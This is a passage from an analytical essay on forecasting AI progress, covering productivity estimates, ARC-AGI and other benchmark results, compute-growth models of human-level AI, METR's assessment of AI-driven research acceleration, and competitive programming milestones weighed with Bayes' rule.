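Multiplying 0.20 by 0.23 and 0.15 gives 0.0069, or about 0.7% over the whole decade. Erdil gets 0.8% from the same inputs because he converts the 15% fall in costs into a 17.6% rise in productivity.

Acemoglu presents his figure of 0.71% as a maximum in the abstract of his 2024 draft, quoted in the Marginal Revolution blog post *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He warns that even this could be too high, because the early evidence comes from tasks that are easy to learn. In harder tasks, the right decision depends on context, and there is no objective measure of success to learn from. This argument is stronger than the multiplication because it gives a reason why some tasks might stay out of reach.

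Erdil objects that the estimate holds the list of automatable tasks fixed. He considers the estimate reasonable for a technology that amounts to "LLMs, but better" (LLMs are large language models), but he expects AI ten years from now to do many things that present systems can't do at all. He cites a table that the AI researcher Andrew Ng published in 2016, showing what AI could and couldn't do. The table omits question answering, reading comprehension, image generation, programming and mathematics. Anyone who had used it to estimate the value of AI in 2025 would have left out most of what people now use AI for.

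Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne made a similar mistake in 2013, when they assumed that computers could only take over tasks for which a programmer could write down the rules. Deep learning soon removed that requirement. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI #197* that anyone who says AI will only do a particular list of things "is reasoning from a bad premise".

The effect of a longer list is easy to calculate. Only the first row of this table is Acemoglu's estimate; the others are illustrations.

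| Tasks exposed | Share of those worth automating | Cost saving | Productivity gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 23% | 15% | 0.7% |
| 42% | 23% | 15% | 1.4% |
| 42% | 50% | 15% | 3.2% |
| 80% | 80% | 15% | 9.6% |
| 80% | 80% | 40% | 25.6% |

Because the inputs multiply, moderate changes to all of them produce a very different forecast. Hulten's theorem is an approximation for small changes, so the last two rows are rough. If the cost saving stayed at 15%, the gain could not exceed 15%, even if AI took over every task in the economy.

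The 42% comes from Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025), which applies Acemoglu's framework with newer inputs. The difference between 20% and 42% does not measure a year's progress in AI. The Penn Wharton figure is the share of jobs in which generative AI could automate at least half of the activities, and both figures draw on the same team's research into which tasks AI could do. The list of those tasks is uncertain even for present systems, regardless of how fast it is growing.

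*Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, also objects that the paper claims to cover AI's effect on the whole economy but sets aside the channels that could matter most, such as research and development. If AI made research more productive, the growth rate itself could rise, and an estimate based on one-off savings on existing tasks would not include that increase.

I would not treat the estimate as refuted, though.

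The ten years run until 2034, and firms often adopt new technology slowly. A critic who expects the list to grow can add a growth rate to the same formula and recalculate.

### Tests that aim at present limits

Some researchers deliberately look for the limits of AI. The best-known effort is the ARC-AGI series from the non-profit ARC Prize, which designs every version to be "easy for humans, hard for AI" (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). The AI researcher François Chollet introduced the first version in 2019 and argued that intelligence is how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Memorised knowledge helps little because each puzzle has its own rule.

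The first version remained hard for AI from 2019 to 2024. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the format but required more steps of reasoning. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that people take about 30 seconds on a typical puzzle from the first version and about 300 seconds on one from the second. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that in May 2025 OpenAI's reasoning model o3 solved 53% of the first version and 3% of the second. The paper treats anything under 5% as noise, so o3 had shown no meaningful ability on the new puzzles. This looked like good evidence for the first-step fallacy, because o3's success on the first version had not carried over to harder puzzles in the same format.

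The limit didn't last. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, a March 2026 survey, puts Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think at 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2. In November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra reached 95.8%, according to ARC Prize results that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

By then ARC Prize had released a third version, which replaces the static puzzles with interactive environments. The player gets no instructions and has to explore, work out the goal, and plan how to reach it. At the launch in March 2026, people could solve all the environments, while leading models scored under 1%. Eight months later, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models.

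| Test | Released | Early score | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | 17% (a 2020 system) | over 96% (by March 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 3% (May 2025) | 95.8% (November 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | under 1% (March 2026) | 70.3% standard, 100% adapted (November 2026) |

These results also suggest that measurements of present abilities depend on the test conditions. The same model scored 70.3% or 100% on ARC-AGI-3 depending on the software around it. On ARC-AGI-2, according to the survey, the best system overall scored 84.6%, but the best entry in a contest that restricted computing resources scored only 24%. A forecaster who wants to know what AI can do now has to decide how much money and engineering to allow, and a low score may partly reflect that choice.

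The speed of the gains can also mislead. ARC Prize selects tasks that current models fail, so scores on a new version start near zero and have little room to fall. A test of randomly chosen tasks would show a higher starting score and a less steep rise. And when scores under 5% are noise, a model can improve considerably before the improvement shows in its score.

Passing these tests doesn't show that AI has human-level intelligence, because ARC puzzles are simple compared with most human problems and test little besides reasoning. *Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) made this point well before models solved the harder versions, so it isn't an excuse invented after the fact. But sceptics who dismiss each test once AI passes it should name another that would change their minds, as ARC Prize does with each new version.

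### Humanity's First Exam

The remaining failures are often on questions that look trivial. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) collected 544 such questions at Google in *Humanity's First Exam*. One asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them, and another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

The questions come in families of four close variants, and the researchers tested 18 models on them repeatedly. The top five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, and reached 100% when one success in four tries was enough. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and all the variants in a family, they averaged 85.8%. The best of the five scored 92.4%, and Faisal (2026) identifies it as GPT-6.2 Astra in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*.

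Much of that drop follows from simple arithmetic. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors fall at random, it will get four answers in a row right 89% of the time and sixteen in a row right 61% of the time. The lower figure shows how much a small error rate matters to someone who needs every answer to be right, rather than a new kind of failure. It supports Marcus's complaint about reliability better than his stories about GPT-3 now do.

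Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. As with ARC, the selection of questions exaggerates the weakness, because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. The exam therefore doesn't measure how often models fail on easy questions in general. But the selection doesn't explain why more reasoning time helped far less with images than with text. That finding is more useful to a forecaster than the score, because more reasoning time has worked as a remedy elsewhere.

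### How long a limit lasts

The evidence that AI can't do something now is much better than the evidence that it won't be able to do it for years. GPT-3 made the mistakes that Marcus and Davis reported, and models couldn't solve ARC-AGI-2 in May 2025 or ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. But anyone who expected either of those benchmark limits to last two years was wrong. In mathematics, Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) described AI in August as "nowhere near as capable" as experienced academics. By late November, Claude and Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, as Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196* (2026).

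This record overrepresents limits that are easy to test. Every ARC puzzle has a definite answer that a computer can check, which gives companies a clear target to train for. It is harder to tell exactly when AI has acquired good judgement about a client's needs, so limits of that kind rarely appear in a list of failed predictions. Some of them have lasted longer than the industry expected, as Mitchell's example of self-driving cars shows.

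A forecaster who expects a limit to last therefore needs evidence about its cause. A low score is weak evidence, since scores on both later ARC tests were close to zero shortly before they rose sharply. It is stronger evidence if every model fails on the same questions, or if larger models and longer reasoning barely help. There is some evidence of this kind for vision. *HumanSightBench* found questions that eight models got wrong, and Kelly and colleagues found that extra reasoning helped little. Yet Acemoglu thought tasks would be hard to learn if they lacked a clear measure of success, and counting mugs has an objective answer. If models still miscount mugs in a few years, the explanation will have to be something else.

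## The case for judging by task difficulty and the inputs to progress

Forecasters can learn very little from a score near zero. Such scores don't show a reliable trend, and the ARC tests showed that AI can later succeed at a task it once almost entirely failed. Erdil, a former Epoch AI researcher, argued in March 2025 that neither AI's present abilities nor their rate of change is a good guide to what will happen beyond the next few years. He prefers to ask how hard a task is for any machine and how fast the resources for solving it are growing.

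### Where extrapolation runs out

Erdil thinks extrapolating trend lines is often the more reliable method for tasks that AI can already do at some minimal level. He objects to using it for tasks where AI scores close to zero, such as most robotics and remote office work in 2025. Good benchmarks for these tasks didn't exist, and if they had, a straight line through the scores might have reached the maximum only after decades or centuries. Erdil wouldn't believe such a forecast, because benchmark scores have repeatedly failed to rise in straight lines.

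One of his examples is a 2012 forecast by the economist Robin Hanson, who asked AI experts how far their field had come towards human-level ability in the previous 20 years and extrapolated from their answers. If an expert said the field had covered a sixth of the distance, the rest would take another hundred years at the same rate. Hanson's forecast was a century or more.

Andrew Ng's 2016 table is another example, because correct forecasts for every item in it would still have missed programming and image generation. Economists then made a similar mistake. The dominant methods from 2012 to 2019 were good at prediction, so economists began to describe AI as a technology that lowers the cost of prediction, but the systems that followed could write text and code. Erdil sees Acemoglu's productivity estimate as the latest case of this mistake.

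He chose these examples in hindsight, and they count more against lists of abilities than against trend lines. The Epoch Capabilities Index can keep rising as AI gains abilities that nobody foresaw, because Epoch AI can add new benchmarks to it. But an index covers only the kinds of task it includes, so a forecaster can't use a chart based on software and mathematics to predict when a robot will be able to cook dinner.

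### What the human brain implies

For tasks that AI can't do at all, Erdil starts from the fact that people can do them. The brain is a physical object with limited resources, so those resources must be enough. He lists four things that would suffice to build a neural network for any mental task a person can perform:

1. **Speed:** 10^15 operations a second, a rough estimate of what the brain does.
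2. **Training computation:** 10^24 operations. A person lives for about a billion (10^9) seconds by the age of 30, and 10^15 × 10^9 = 10^24.
3. **A learning algorithm:** one much smaller than 100 megabytes, a limit that Erdil bases on the size of the genome, and one that an evolutionary search could find with far fewer than 10^45 operations. The second figure comes from physical limits on how much useful computation could have happened during evolution.
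4. **Data:** as much as a person takes in over a lifetime of learning.

Erdil thought AI companies already had enough speed, training computation and data for most tasks. The largest training runs had passed 10^24 operations only about two years earlier. Since AI was still worse than people at many things, he concluded that the companies lacked the right algorithms.

To estimate when researchers might find it, he treats AI research as a search that uses up computation. He puts the total so far at somewhere between 10^26 and 10^30 operations. Nobody knows how much more the search needs, so he spreads the probability evenly over the orders of magnitude (factors of ten) between that total and 10^45. Success is then as likely between 10^31 and 10^32 operations as between 10^41 and 10^42, although the second range contains ten billion times as many operations. The formula is:

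chance of success = orders of magnitude covered / orders of magnitude remaining

Erdil expected the total to grow about a thousandfold, or three orders of magnitude, by the end of the decade. Between 15 and 19 orders of magnitude remained, so the chance of human-level AI by 2030 was between 3/19 and 3/15, or 16% to 20%. He halved the 20% in case the model was wrong, which left 10%.

He thinks the true chance is significantly higher. The algorithm that evolution produced has to run in a brain that uses very little energy, and each person has to learn everything from scratch. A company can make up for a worse algorithm with a much larger training run, then spread the cost over millions of copies of the trained model.

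### How much depends on the assumptions

The formula is simple enough to apply to other inputs. The first row of this table uses Erdil's figures, and none of the percentages have been halved yet.

| Most the search could need | Growth in computation | Chance if 10^26 already spent | Chance if 10^30 already spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^45 | 1,000-fold | 16% | 20% |
| 10^45 | 100-fold | 11% | 13% |
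| 10^40 | 1,000-fold | 21% | 30% |
| 10^35 | 1,000-fold | 33% | 60% |

The upper limit matters most. Evolution works by blind variation and was not directed at intelligence in particular, while researchers start from methods that already work and have some idea why. It would be surprising if they needed anything like 10^45 operations, and a lower limit raises the chance considerably. Erdil calls his version conservative, which seems fair for the upper limit.

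Other doubts matter less than one might expect. Most of the computation in AI goes into training and running known kinds of model rather than testing new algorithms. If only 1% goes into testing new algorithms, the starting point moves down by two orders of magnitude and the chance becomes 14% to 18%. The estimate of the brain's speed could matter more. In 1999 the futurist Ray Kurzweil combined an estimate of 10^16 operations a second with Moore's law to predict human-level AI in 2029. A brain ten times faster than Erdil assumes makes little difference, but if it is a thousand times faster, training would take 10^27 operations and the algorithm would no longer be the only thing missing.

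The even spread is harder to defend or attack, because it expresses ignorance. No one has evidence on whether the answer lies between 10^31 and 10^32 operations. Halving the result is also a judgement. It gives the model an even chance of being right and assumes that if the model is wrong, human-level AI won't arrive by 2030. But the model could also be wrong by underestimating the chance that it will.

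The calculation is therefore better at showing that confident forecasts are unjustified than at predicting a date. Someone who considers human-level AI by 2030 practically impossible has to explain why the search can't succeed within the next three orders of magnitude. But the method still makes it more likely that human-level AI won't arrive by 2030.

Erdil's approach also predicts the order in which AI will match people at different tasks, which is easier to check. He expects AI to do so first where it has plenty of data and evolution has given people no especially good algorithm. Science fits that description better than seeing and moving, which evolution has refined for hundreds of millions of years. An influential study of jobs had treated a need for scientific skills as a sign that a task would be hard to automate, but Erdil thought it was a sign of the opposite. By late 2026 AI had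 proved famous theorems and still miscounted coffee mugs, as he would have expected. Mitchell had expected something similar because of the same paradox, though with much more doubt about where AI was heading.

### Growth in computing power

A thousandfold increase over five years requires roughly fourfold growth every year. Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You estimated in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, published by Epoch AI in October 2026, that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. At 2.5-fold a year, the increase over five years is only about a hundredfold, as in the second row of the table.

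Luke Emberson estimated in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that total capacity, as opposed to sales, has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If sales continue to grow 2.5-fold a year, growth in the total will eventually slow to the same rate. Even then, each year's new chips would provide more computing power than all earlier chips combined.

Someone who argues from the rate of progress could read the slowdown in chip sales as a sign that one cause of the trend is weakening. But AI's measured abilities didn't slow down as well. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reported strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures. In November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, above the earlier trend for reasoning models. A forecaster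 who relies on trends has some reason to trust the scores more than chip sales, at least until the scores slow down too.

Someone who argues from present abilities can learn little from either growth rate about what AI will be able to do. If models miscount mugs because of how they process images, more chips will let companies run those models at lower cost but won't correct the error. Chips affect how widely people can use the abilities AI already has. Jason Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. Present abilities could therefore spread faster than the growth in raw computing power suggests.

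On Erdil's approach, the slowdown roughly halves the speed of the search, from 0.78 orders of magnitude a year at sixfold annual growth to 0.40 at 2.5-fold growth. That lowers the chance of success by any given year, but it's no reason to expect progress to stop.

The leading companies may also be growing faster than the industry. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic's spending on computing has grown fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. A company can grow faster than the world's supply of chips by buying a larger share of it, but it can't increase its share indefinitely.

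In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) at the policy institute RAND consider computing trends one of the few inputs to AI forecasts with real predictive value, because they follow from the economics of hardware. They want outsiders to test models built on these trends as rigorously as climate models. To watch for sudden gains in ability, however, they recommend tracking how much AI is speeding up AI research.

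### Why feedback would bend the line

Suppose a company takes a year to make one step of progress, and each step gives it better AI that makes its researchers 25% faster. The second step then takes 0.8 years, the third takes 0.64, and in theory an infinite number of steps fit into five years. Now suppose each step is also 25% harder than the one before, because the company has already used the easiest ideas. The two effects cancel out, and every step takes a year.

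Before AI did much of the research, companies kept up a steady pace by hiring more people and buying more chips as ideas got harder to find, so a forecaster could treat the rate of progress as roughly fixed. Once AI does a large part of the work, that rate depends on how good the AI already is. A forecast that extends the rate from before this change will probably be too low, and one that extends a later rate will also be wrong unless the feedback from AI's abilities to its rate of progress stays exactly as strong as it is now.

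METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) mentions economic models in which automating AI research compresses many years of progress into months. But the first example reaches an infinite number of steps only because each step eventually takes almost no time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that growth can become infinite only if the generation time, the time for one trip around the loop, rapidly approaches zero. If training and testing a new model always takes at least three months, progress in the example settles after about four years at four steps a year, which is still four times the original pace. The paper also describes growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite, so forecasters can consider outcomes between a steady trend and an explosion.

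### Naam's case against a runaway loop

In September 2026, Naam doubted that AI's self-improvement could sustain itself. He agrees that AI is already helping to improve itself, and he expects progress to be extremely fast by the standards of almost any other technology. But he estimates that the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger than it is now just to keep going on its own.

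In terms of the example, each step might make the next one 25% harder but make researchers only 2% to 5% faster. Without more people and chips, each step would then take about a fifth longer than the last. Naam argues that keeping up the present pace takes exponentially more resources, and that better AI may be needed just to prevent a slowdown. He also thinks real AI research is harder than benchmark tasks, and that impressive gains on paper bring sharply diminishing returns in practice.

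His estimate depends on measurements that are still poor, and he asks for better data. He also admits he could be wrong, since forecasters have often underestimated AI. He based his case partly on seeing no signs of acceleration, and new evidence on that point arrived within six weeks.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

On 5 November METR published the results of an investigation inside Anthropic. A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks there, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training computation, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

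METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the earlier period, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR wouldn't be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3.

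Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and the low end would hardly be a speed-up. The figure also falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. That could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than others are. Unreleased models matter too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that with public models alone, one could see a single jump at Claude Mythos and otherwise no change in pace. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, the usual name for this feedback loop.)

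METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation doesn't explain the speed-up, which fits Epoch AI's finding that growth in chip sales has slowed.

The public figures support the claim that progress sped up, but readers can't check most of the reasons for crediting AI. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative because that evidence could accelerate other developers. METR also says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The cause of the speed-up matters more to a forecaster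 than its size, because a speed-up from a new training method may happen only once, while one from AI labour can lead to further speed-ups.

### What a doubling implies

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works out in three steps how much AI must be helping researchers if METR is right. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the hidden evidence.

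First, progress comes from better methods and larger training runs. If each used to contribute half, and training runs grow no faster than before, methods must improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.

Second, finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, output is proportional to the square root of labour × computing power. With the same computing power, finding better methods two to three times as fast would take four to nine times as much labour.

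Third, faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the help from AI has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra estimates that after several months, this help would need to have grown about tenfold.

Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold increase, which is close to the calculated four to nine times. But people may overestimate how much a tool helps them, and the calculation is sensitive to labour's assumed share of research output. If that share is 70% instead of half, the result falls to about three to five times.

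The size of the effect surprised professional forecasters. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Mowshowitz. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that METR's figures imply a speed-up of 1.7 times from AI alone. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%.

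At least at Anthropic, this contradicts Naam's observation that progress wasn't accelerating. It doesn't show that the loop can run without ever more people and chips, which he doubts. A company could double its pace once and then hold that pace or slow down again.

In *Updates from METR report*, the researcher Tom Davidson (2026) divides the feedback loop in AI research into three links: better AI adds research labour, more labour adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. He now thinks the first link is much stronger than he had believed. If METR is wrong to credit AI for the progress, he says, then progress must have become easier for some other reason, and the third link is stronger instead.

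Davidson has changed his mind only a little about the second link. Some economists thought that a shortage of computing power for experiments would prevent extra labour from making much difference. A doubling of the pace is evidence against that view if AI labour caused it, but the shortage could still appear later, because AI has multiplied the labour but not the chips. Davidson thinks it "still could go either way". If experiments do become the bottleneck, how quickly companies can add computing power will again limit how fast AI improves.

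## How much a surprising result should change a forecast: competitive programming from 2022 to 2026

After reading METR's report, Davidson changed his mind a lot about one link in the feedback loop and only a little about another. The same surprise can be strong evidence on one question and weak evidence on a related one, so forecasters need a way to work out how much it should change each forecast. Competitive programming has produced many such surprises. AlphaCode reached roughly the level of a median contestant in February 2022, and within four and a half years AI systems were beating the best human programmers in live finals. At almost every step, some people were astonished and others explained why the result meant less than it seemed to.

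### GPT-4 and the September 2021 cutoff

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contained the next widely discussed result, a Codeforces rating of 392 for GPT-4, which was below the 5th percentile of contestants. Although it looked like a step backwards, this result doesn't really belong on the same trend line as AlphaCode's. AlphaCode was a specialised system that could write a million programs per problem, while GPT-4 was a general-purpose model.

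GPT-4 looked far better on older problems. AI Snake Oil's *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, describes a test by Horace He in which GPT-4 solved ten out of ten easy Codeforces problems from before 2021 and none of ten recent ones. GPT-4's training data ended in September 2021, and Narayanan and Kapoor found that it regularly solved easy problems from before 5 September 2021 but none from after 12 September. When they gave it only a problem's title, it produced a link to the contest the problem came from, although it had no internet access.

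Each group had only ten problems, but the difference was so large that the small sample hardly matters. If GPT-4 had been equally good at both groups, the chance of all ten successes falling on the old problems would be 1 in 184,756. *Competition-Level Problems are Effective LLM Evaluators* (2023) also found that GPT-4 did far worse on problems from after September 2021, whatever their difficulty or type.

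A drop like this could also mean that newer problems are harder. To tell the two explanations apart, Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2023), in *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time*, counted how often each problem's name appeared on the code-sharing website GitHub. Among problems from before the cutoff, GPT-4 did better on those that appeared more often, even after allowing for difficulty. Among later problems, that relationship disappeared. Contamination would produce this difference between earlier and later problems, but an increase in difficulty would not.

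Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that GPT-4 had at least partly memorised its answers, and that human exams are a poor guide to what a model can do in a real job. OpenAI maintained that contamination made little difference on most of the exams in its report. But they didn't disagree about Codeforces, because OpenAI had used recent problems and reported the poor result. So in 2023, someone arguing from present abilities had good evidence that language models could rarely invent an algorithm for a problem they hadn't seen.

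### The first reasoning models

That evidence was out of date within two years. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) gives these results from simulated Codeforces contests, all held after the models' training data ended:

| System | Codeforces rating | Percentile |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (not a reasoning model) | 808 | 11th |
| o1-preview | 1258 | 62nd |
| o1 | 1673 | 89th |
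| o1-ioi (o1 with extra training and a selection method) | 2214 | 98th |
| o3 | 2724 | 99.8th |

Codeforces ratings work like chess ratings. Problems have ratings too, and a contestant with rating r solves a problem with rating d with this probability:

chance of solving = 1 / (1 + 10^((d − r)/400))

Each 400-point increase in rating multiplies the odds of solving a given problem by ten, so ratings are log-odds in different units. The 1,051-point rise from o1 to o3 multiplied those odds by more than 400.

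OpenAI also entered o1-ioi in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), the main programming contest for school pupils. The model had the same ten hours as the contestants to solve six problems, with up to 50 submissions for each. It scored 213 out of 600 points, which placed it in the 49th percentile. A gold medal required about 360. OpenAI later ran o3 on the same problems and reported a score of 395.64.

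OpenAI concluded that more reinforcement learning and more computing time reliably improve performance, which is an argument from the trend. The o3 result is also relevant to Davis's worry about AlphaCode's million candidate programs. With o1-ioi, OpenAI generated 10,000 candidates for every part of each problem, and its engineers designed an elaborate method for choosing among them. With o3, they generated about 1,000 per problem and submitted the 50 on which the model had spent the most computation. During training, o3 had learned to write a slow but simple program and use it to check its faster one.

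### LiveCodeBench Pro

*LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, June 2025) disputed reports that AI now outperformed elite programmers. The team, which included medallists from international contests, collected 584 problems as contests released them. They classed problems rated up to 2000 as easy, those up to 3000 as medium, and the rest as hard. The best of 20 models, OpenAI's o4-mini-high, solved 83.1% of the easy problems and 53.5% of the medium ones on a single try, but no model solved a hard one.

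Zheng and colleagues also compared 125 failed programs by OpenAI's o3-mini with 125 by people of similar rating. The model made 34 more errors in the logic of its algorithms than the people did, and 25 fewer in turning an algorithm into code. Models did worst on problems that depend on a clever observation and then need only a short program. They concluded that high scores came mostly from precise coding and the use of tools, "not superior reasoning".

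Their error analysis supports this conclusion better than the 0% does. They estimated o4-mini-high's rating at 2116, and the formula gives a contestant with that rating a 0.6% chance of solving a problem rated 3000. A score of zero on the hard problems is therefore about what anyone would expect from the model's results on the easier ones, so it isn't separate evidence of a barrier.

OpenAI had reported a rating of 2719 for o4-mini, about 600 points higher than Zheng and colleagues found. OpenAI gave the model several tries and let it run code, while Zheng and colleagues allowed one try and no tools. When they gave a medium-effort version of the model ten tries, its rating rose from 1793 to 2334. They attributed most of the remaining gap to tools, which let a model fix code that doesn't compile, test it on the examples, and look for patterns by brute force.

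*Humanity's Last Code Exam* (2025), published the same month, reached a more optimistic conclusion. It tested models on past problems from the IOI and the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), the main contest for university teams. Some models reached medal level, and the researchers expected gold-medal performance in the near future. Old problems are more likely to have appeared in the models' training data, but the forecast came true within three months.

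### The finals of 2025

AtCoder, a Japanese contest website, holds annual finals in two divisions. The algorithm division requires exact, efficient solutions. In the heuristic division, contestants spend hours improving an approximate solution to a problem too complex to solve exactly. OpenAI entered a model in the 2025 heuristic final against 12 people. The model led for most of the ten hours but finished second to the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak, known as Psyho, who wrote that humanity had prevailed "for now". heise's *AI loses in coding duel* reports that the model and its human opponents used identical hardware.

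Particle.news' *Human Programmer Edges Out OpenAI Model by 9.5% in AtCoder Finals* adds that AtCoder's Yoichi Iwata thought the model excelled at raw optimisation but was less creative than people. OpenAI stressed that no AI had previously finished in the top three of a major programming contest. Both descriptions were accurate, but Iwata was describing what the model still lacked, while OpenAI was describing how far AI had come.

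In September, Google and OpenAI both took part in the ICPC finals. *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* (Lin and Cheng, 2025) reports that an advanced version of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved 10 of the 12 problems in the five hours allowed, enough for second place among 139 teams. It also solved a problem that no university team did, about filling reservoirs through a network of ducts. Lin and Cheng called the result a significant step towards artificial general intelligence.

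OpenAI's system solved all 12 ICPC problems, and the best human team solved 11. OpenAI's Mostafa Rohaninejad, quoted by the programmer Willison (2025), said the system's first answer was right on 11 problems and it needed nine attempts on the hardest. The system combined GPT-5 with an experimental model, and OpenAI had not trained any model specifically for the ICPC.

About half a year after Zheng and colleagues found that no model could solve any hard problem, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 33% of a newer hard set from LiveCodeBench Pro. The Forecasting Research Institute reports this result in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* and concludes that the typical expert was substantially underestimating progress.

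### First place in 2026

OpenAI entered both AtCoder finals in 2026. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reports that the organisers chose a heuristic problem designed to favour people, and that OpenAI's system still won easily. Dębiak guessed that people would have needed at least a few more days to match its score.

In the algorithm final, the system solved all five problems. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) gives its score as 8,300 points, against 4,300 for the best human. According to AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm* (2026), 8,300 was the maximum. No human solved problems C or E. OpenAI's Borys Minaiev, a former ICPC champion, said the two hardest problems were well beyond any AtCoder problem his team had seen, and that six months earlier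 the system would have failed most of the set.

Understanding AI said this was probably the last time people had a realistic chance of beating the top models in a programming contest. Its subtitle says that human programmers aren't obsolete, "at least not yet". These claims are compatible because a contest tests a small part of a programmer's job.

A month later, a team at the chip company Nvidia ran its own system on the 2026 IOI problems while the contest was taking place. The system scored 535.4 out of 600, according to *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026). The winning contestant, Xu Qiwen of China, scored 498.27 (Global Times, *China tops medal table at International Olympiad in Informatics*, 2026). Ficek and colleagues believe that no AI system had previously outscored the top human on an IOI problem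 set, but they warn that their findings may not apply outside competitive programming.

### When a surprise is evidence

A result is evidence for one hypothesis over another only to the extent that the first predicted it better. Bayes' rule expresses this in terms of odds:

odds after the result = odds before × (chance of the result if A is true / chance of the result if B is true)

Suppose that in the summer of 2025 a forecaster considers two views equally likely. The first is that models will keep improving at contests as they have been. The second is that they will soon stop improving because they code precisely but can't find new insights. The forecaster thinks an AI system has a 60% chance of a gold-level score at the ICPC finals if the first view is right and a 15% chance if the second is. These probabilities are invented for illustration. A gold-level score is four times as likely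 on the first view, so seeing one should move the odds from 1:1 to 4:1 and raise the forecaster's confidence in the trend from 50% to 80%.

A failure should lower the same forecaster's confidence in the trend from 50% to 32%, because it has a 40% chance if the trend continues and an 85% chance if it doesn't. Anyone who treats success as a breakthrough and failure as a temporary setback is not weighing the evidence properly.

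How astonishing a result feels is a poor measure of its value as evidence. AlphaCode astonished both Aaronson and Davis. If two people each gave a result a 2% chance, it can't help decide which of them is right, although it should make both less sure that they understand the subject.

How strongly a result supports a claim also depends on the rival hypothesis. Gemini's gold-level score was good evidence against the view that models lack the insight for hard contest problems. It was much weaker evidence for Lin and Cheng's claim about general intelligence, because a sceptic who thinks contests require only a narrow skill could also have predicted the score.

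Two results from the same contest should count for less than two independent results. If Google's system can win gold, OpenAI's probably can too, whichever view is right. Suppose that once Google has succeeded, the chance of OpenAI's success is 80% on the first view and 60% on the second. OpenAI's success then raises the forecaster's confidence in the first view only from 80% to 84%. Treating the two results as independent would raise it to 94%.

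### Leaked answers and unreported failures

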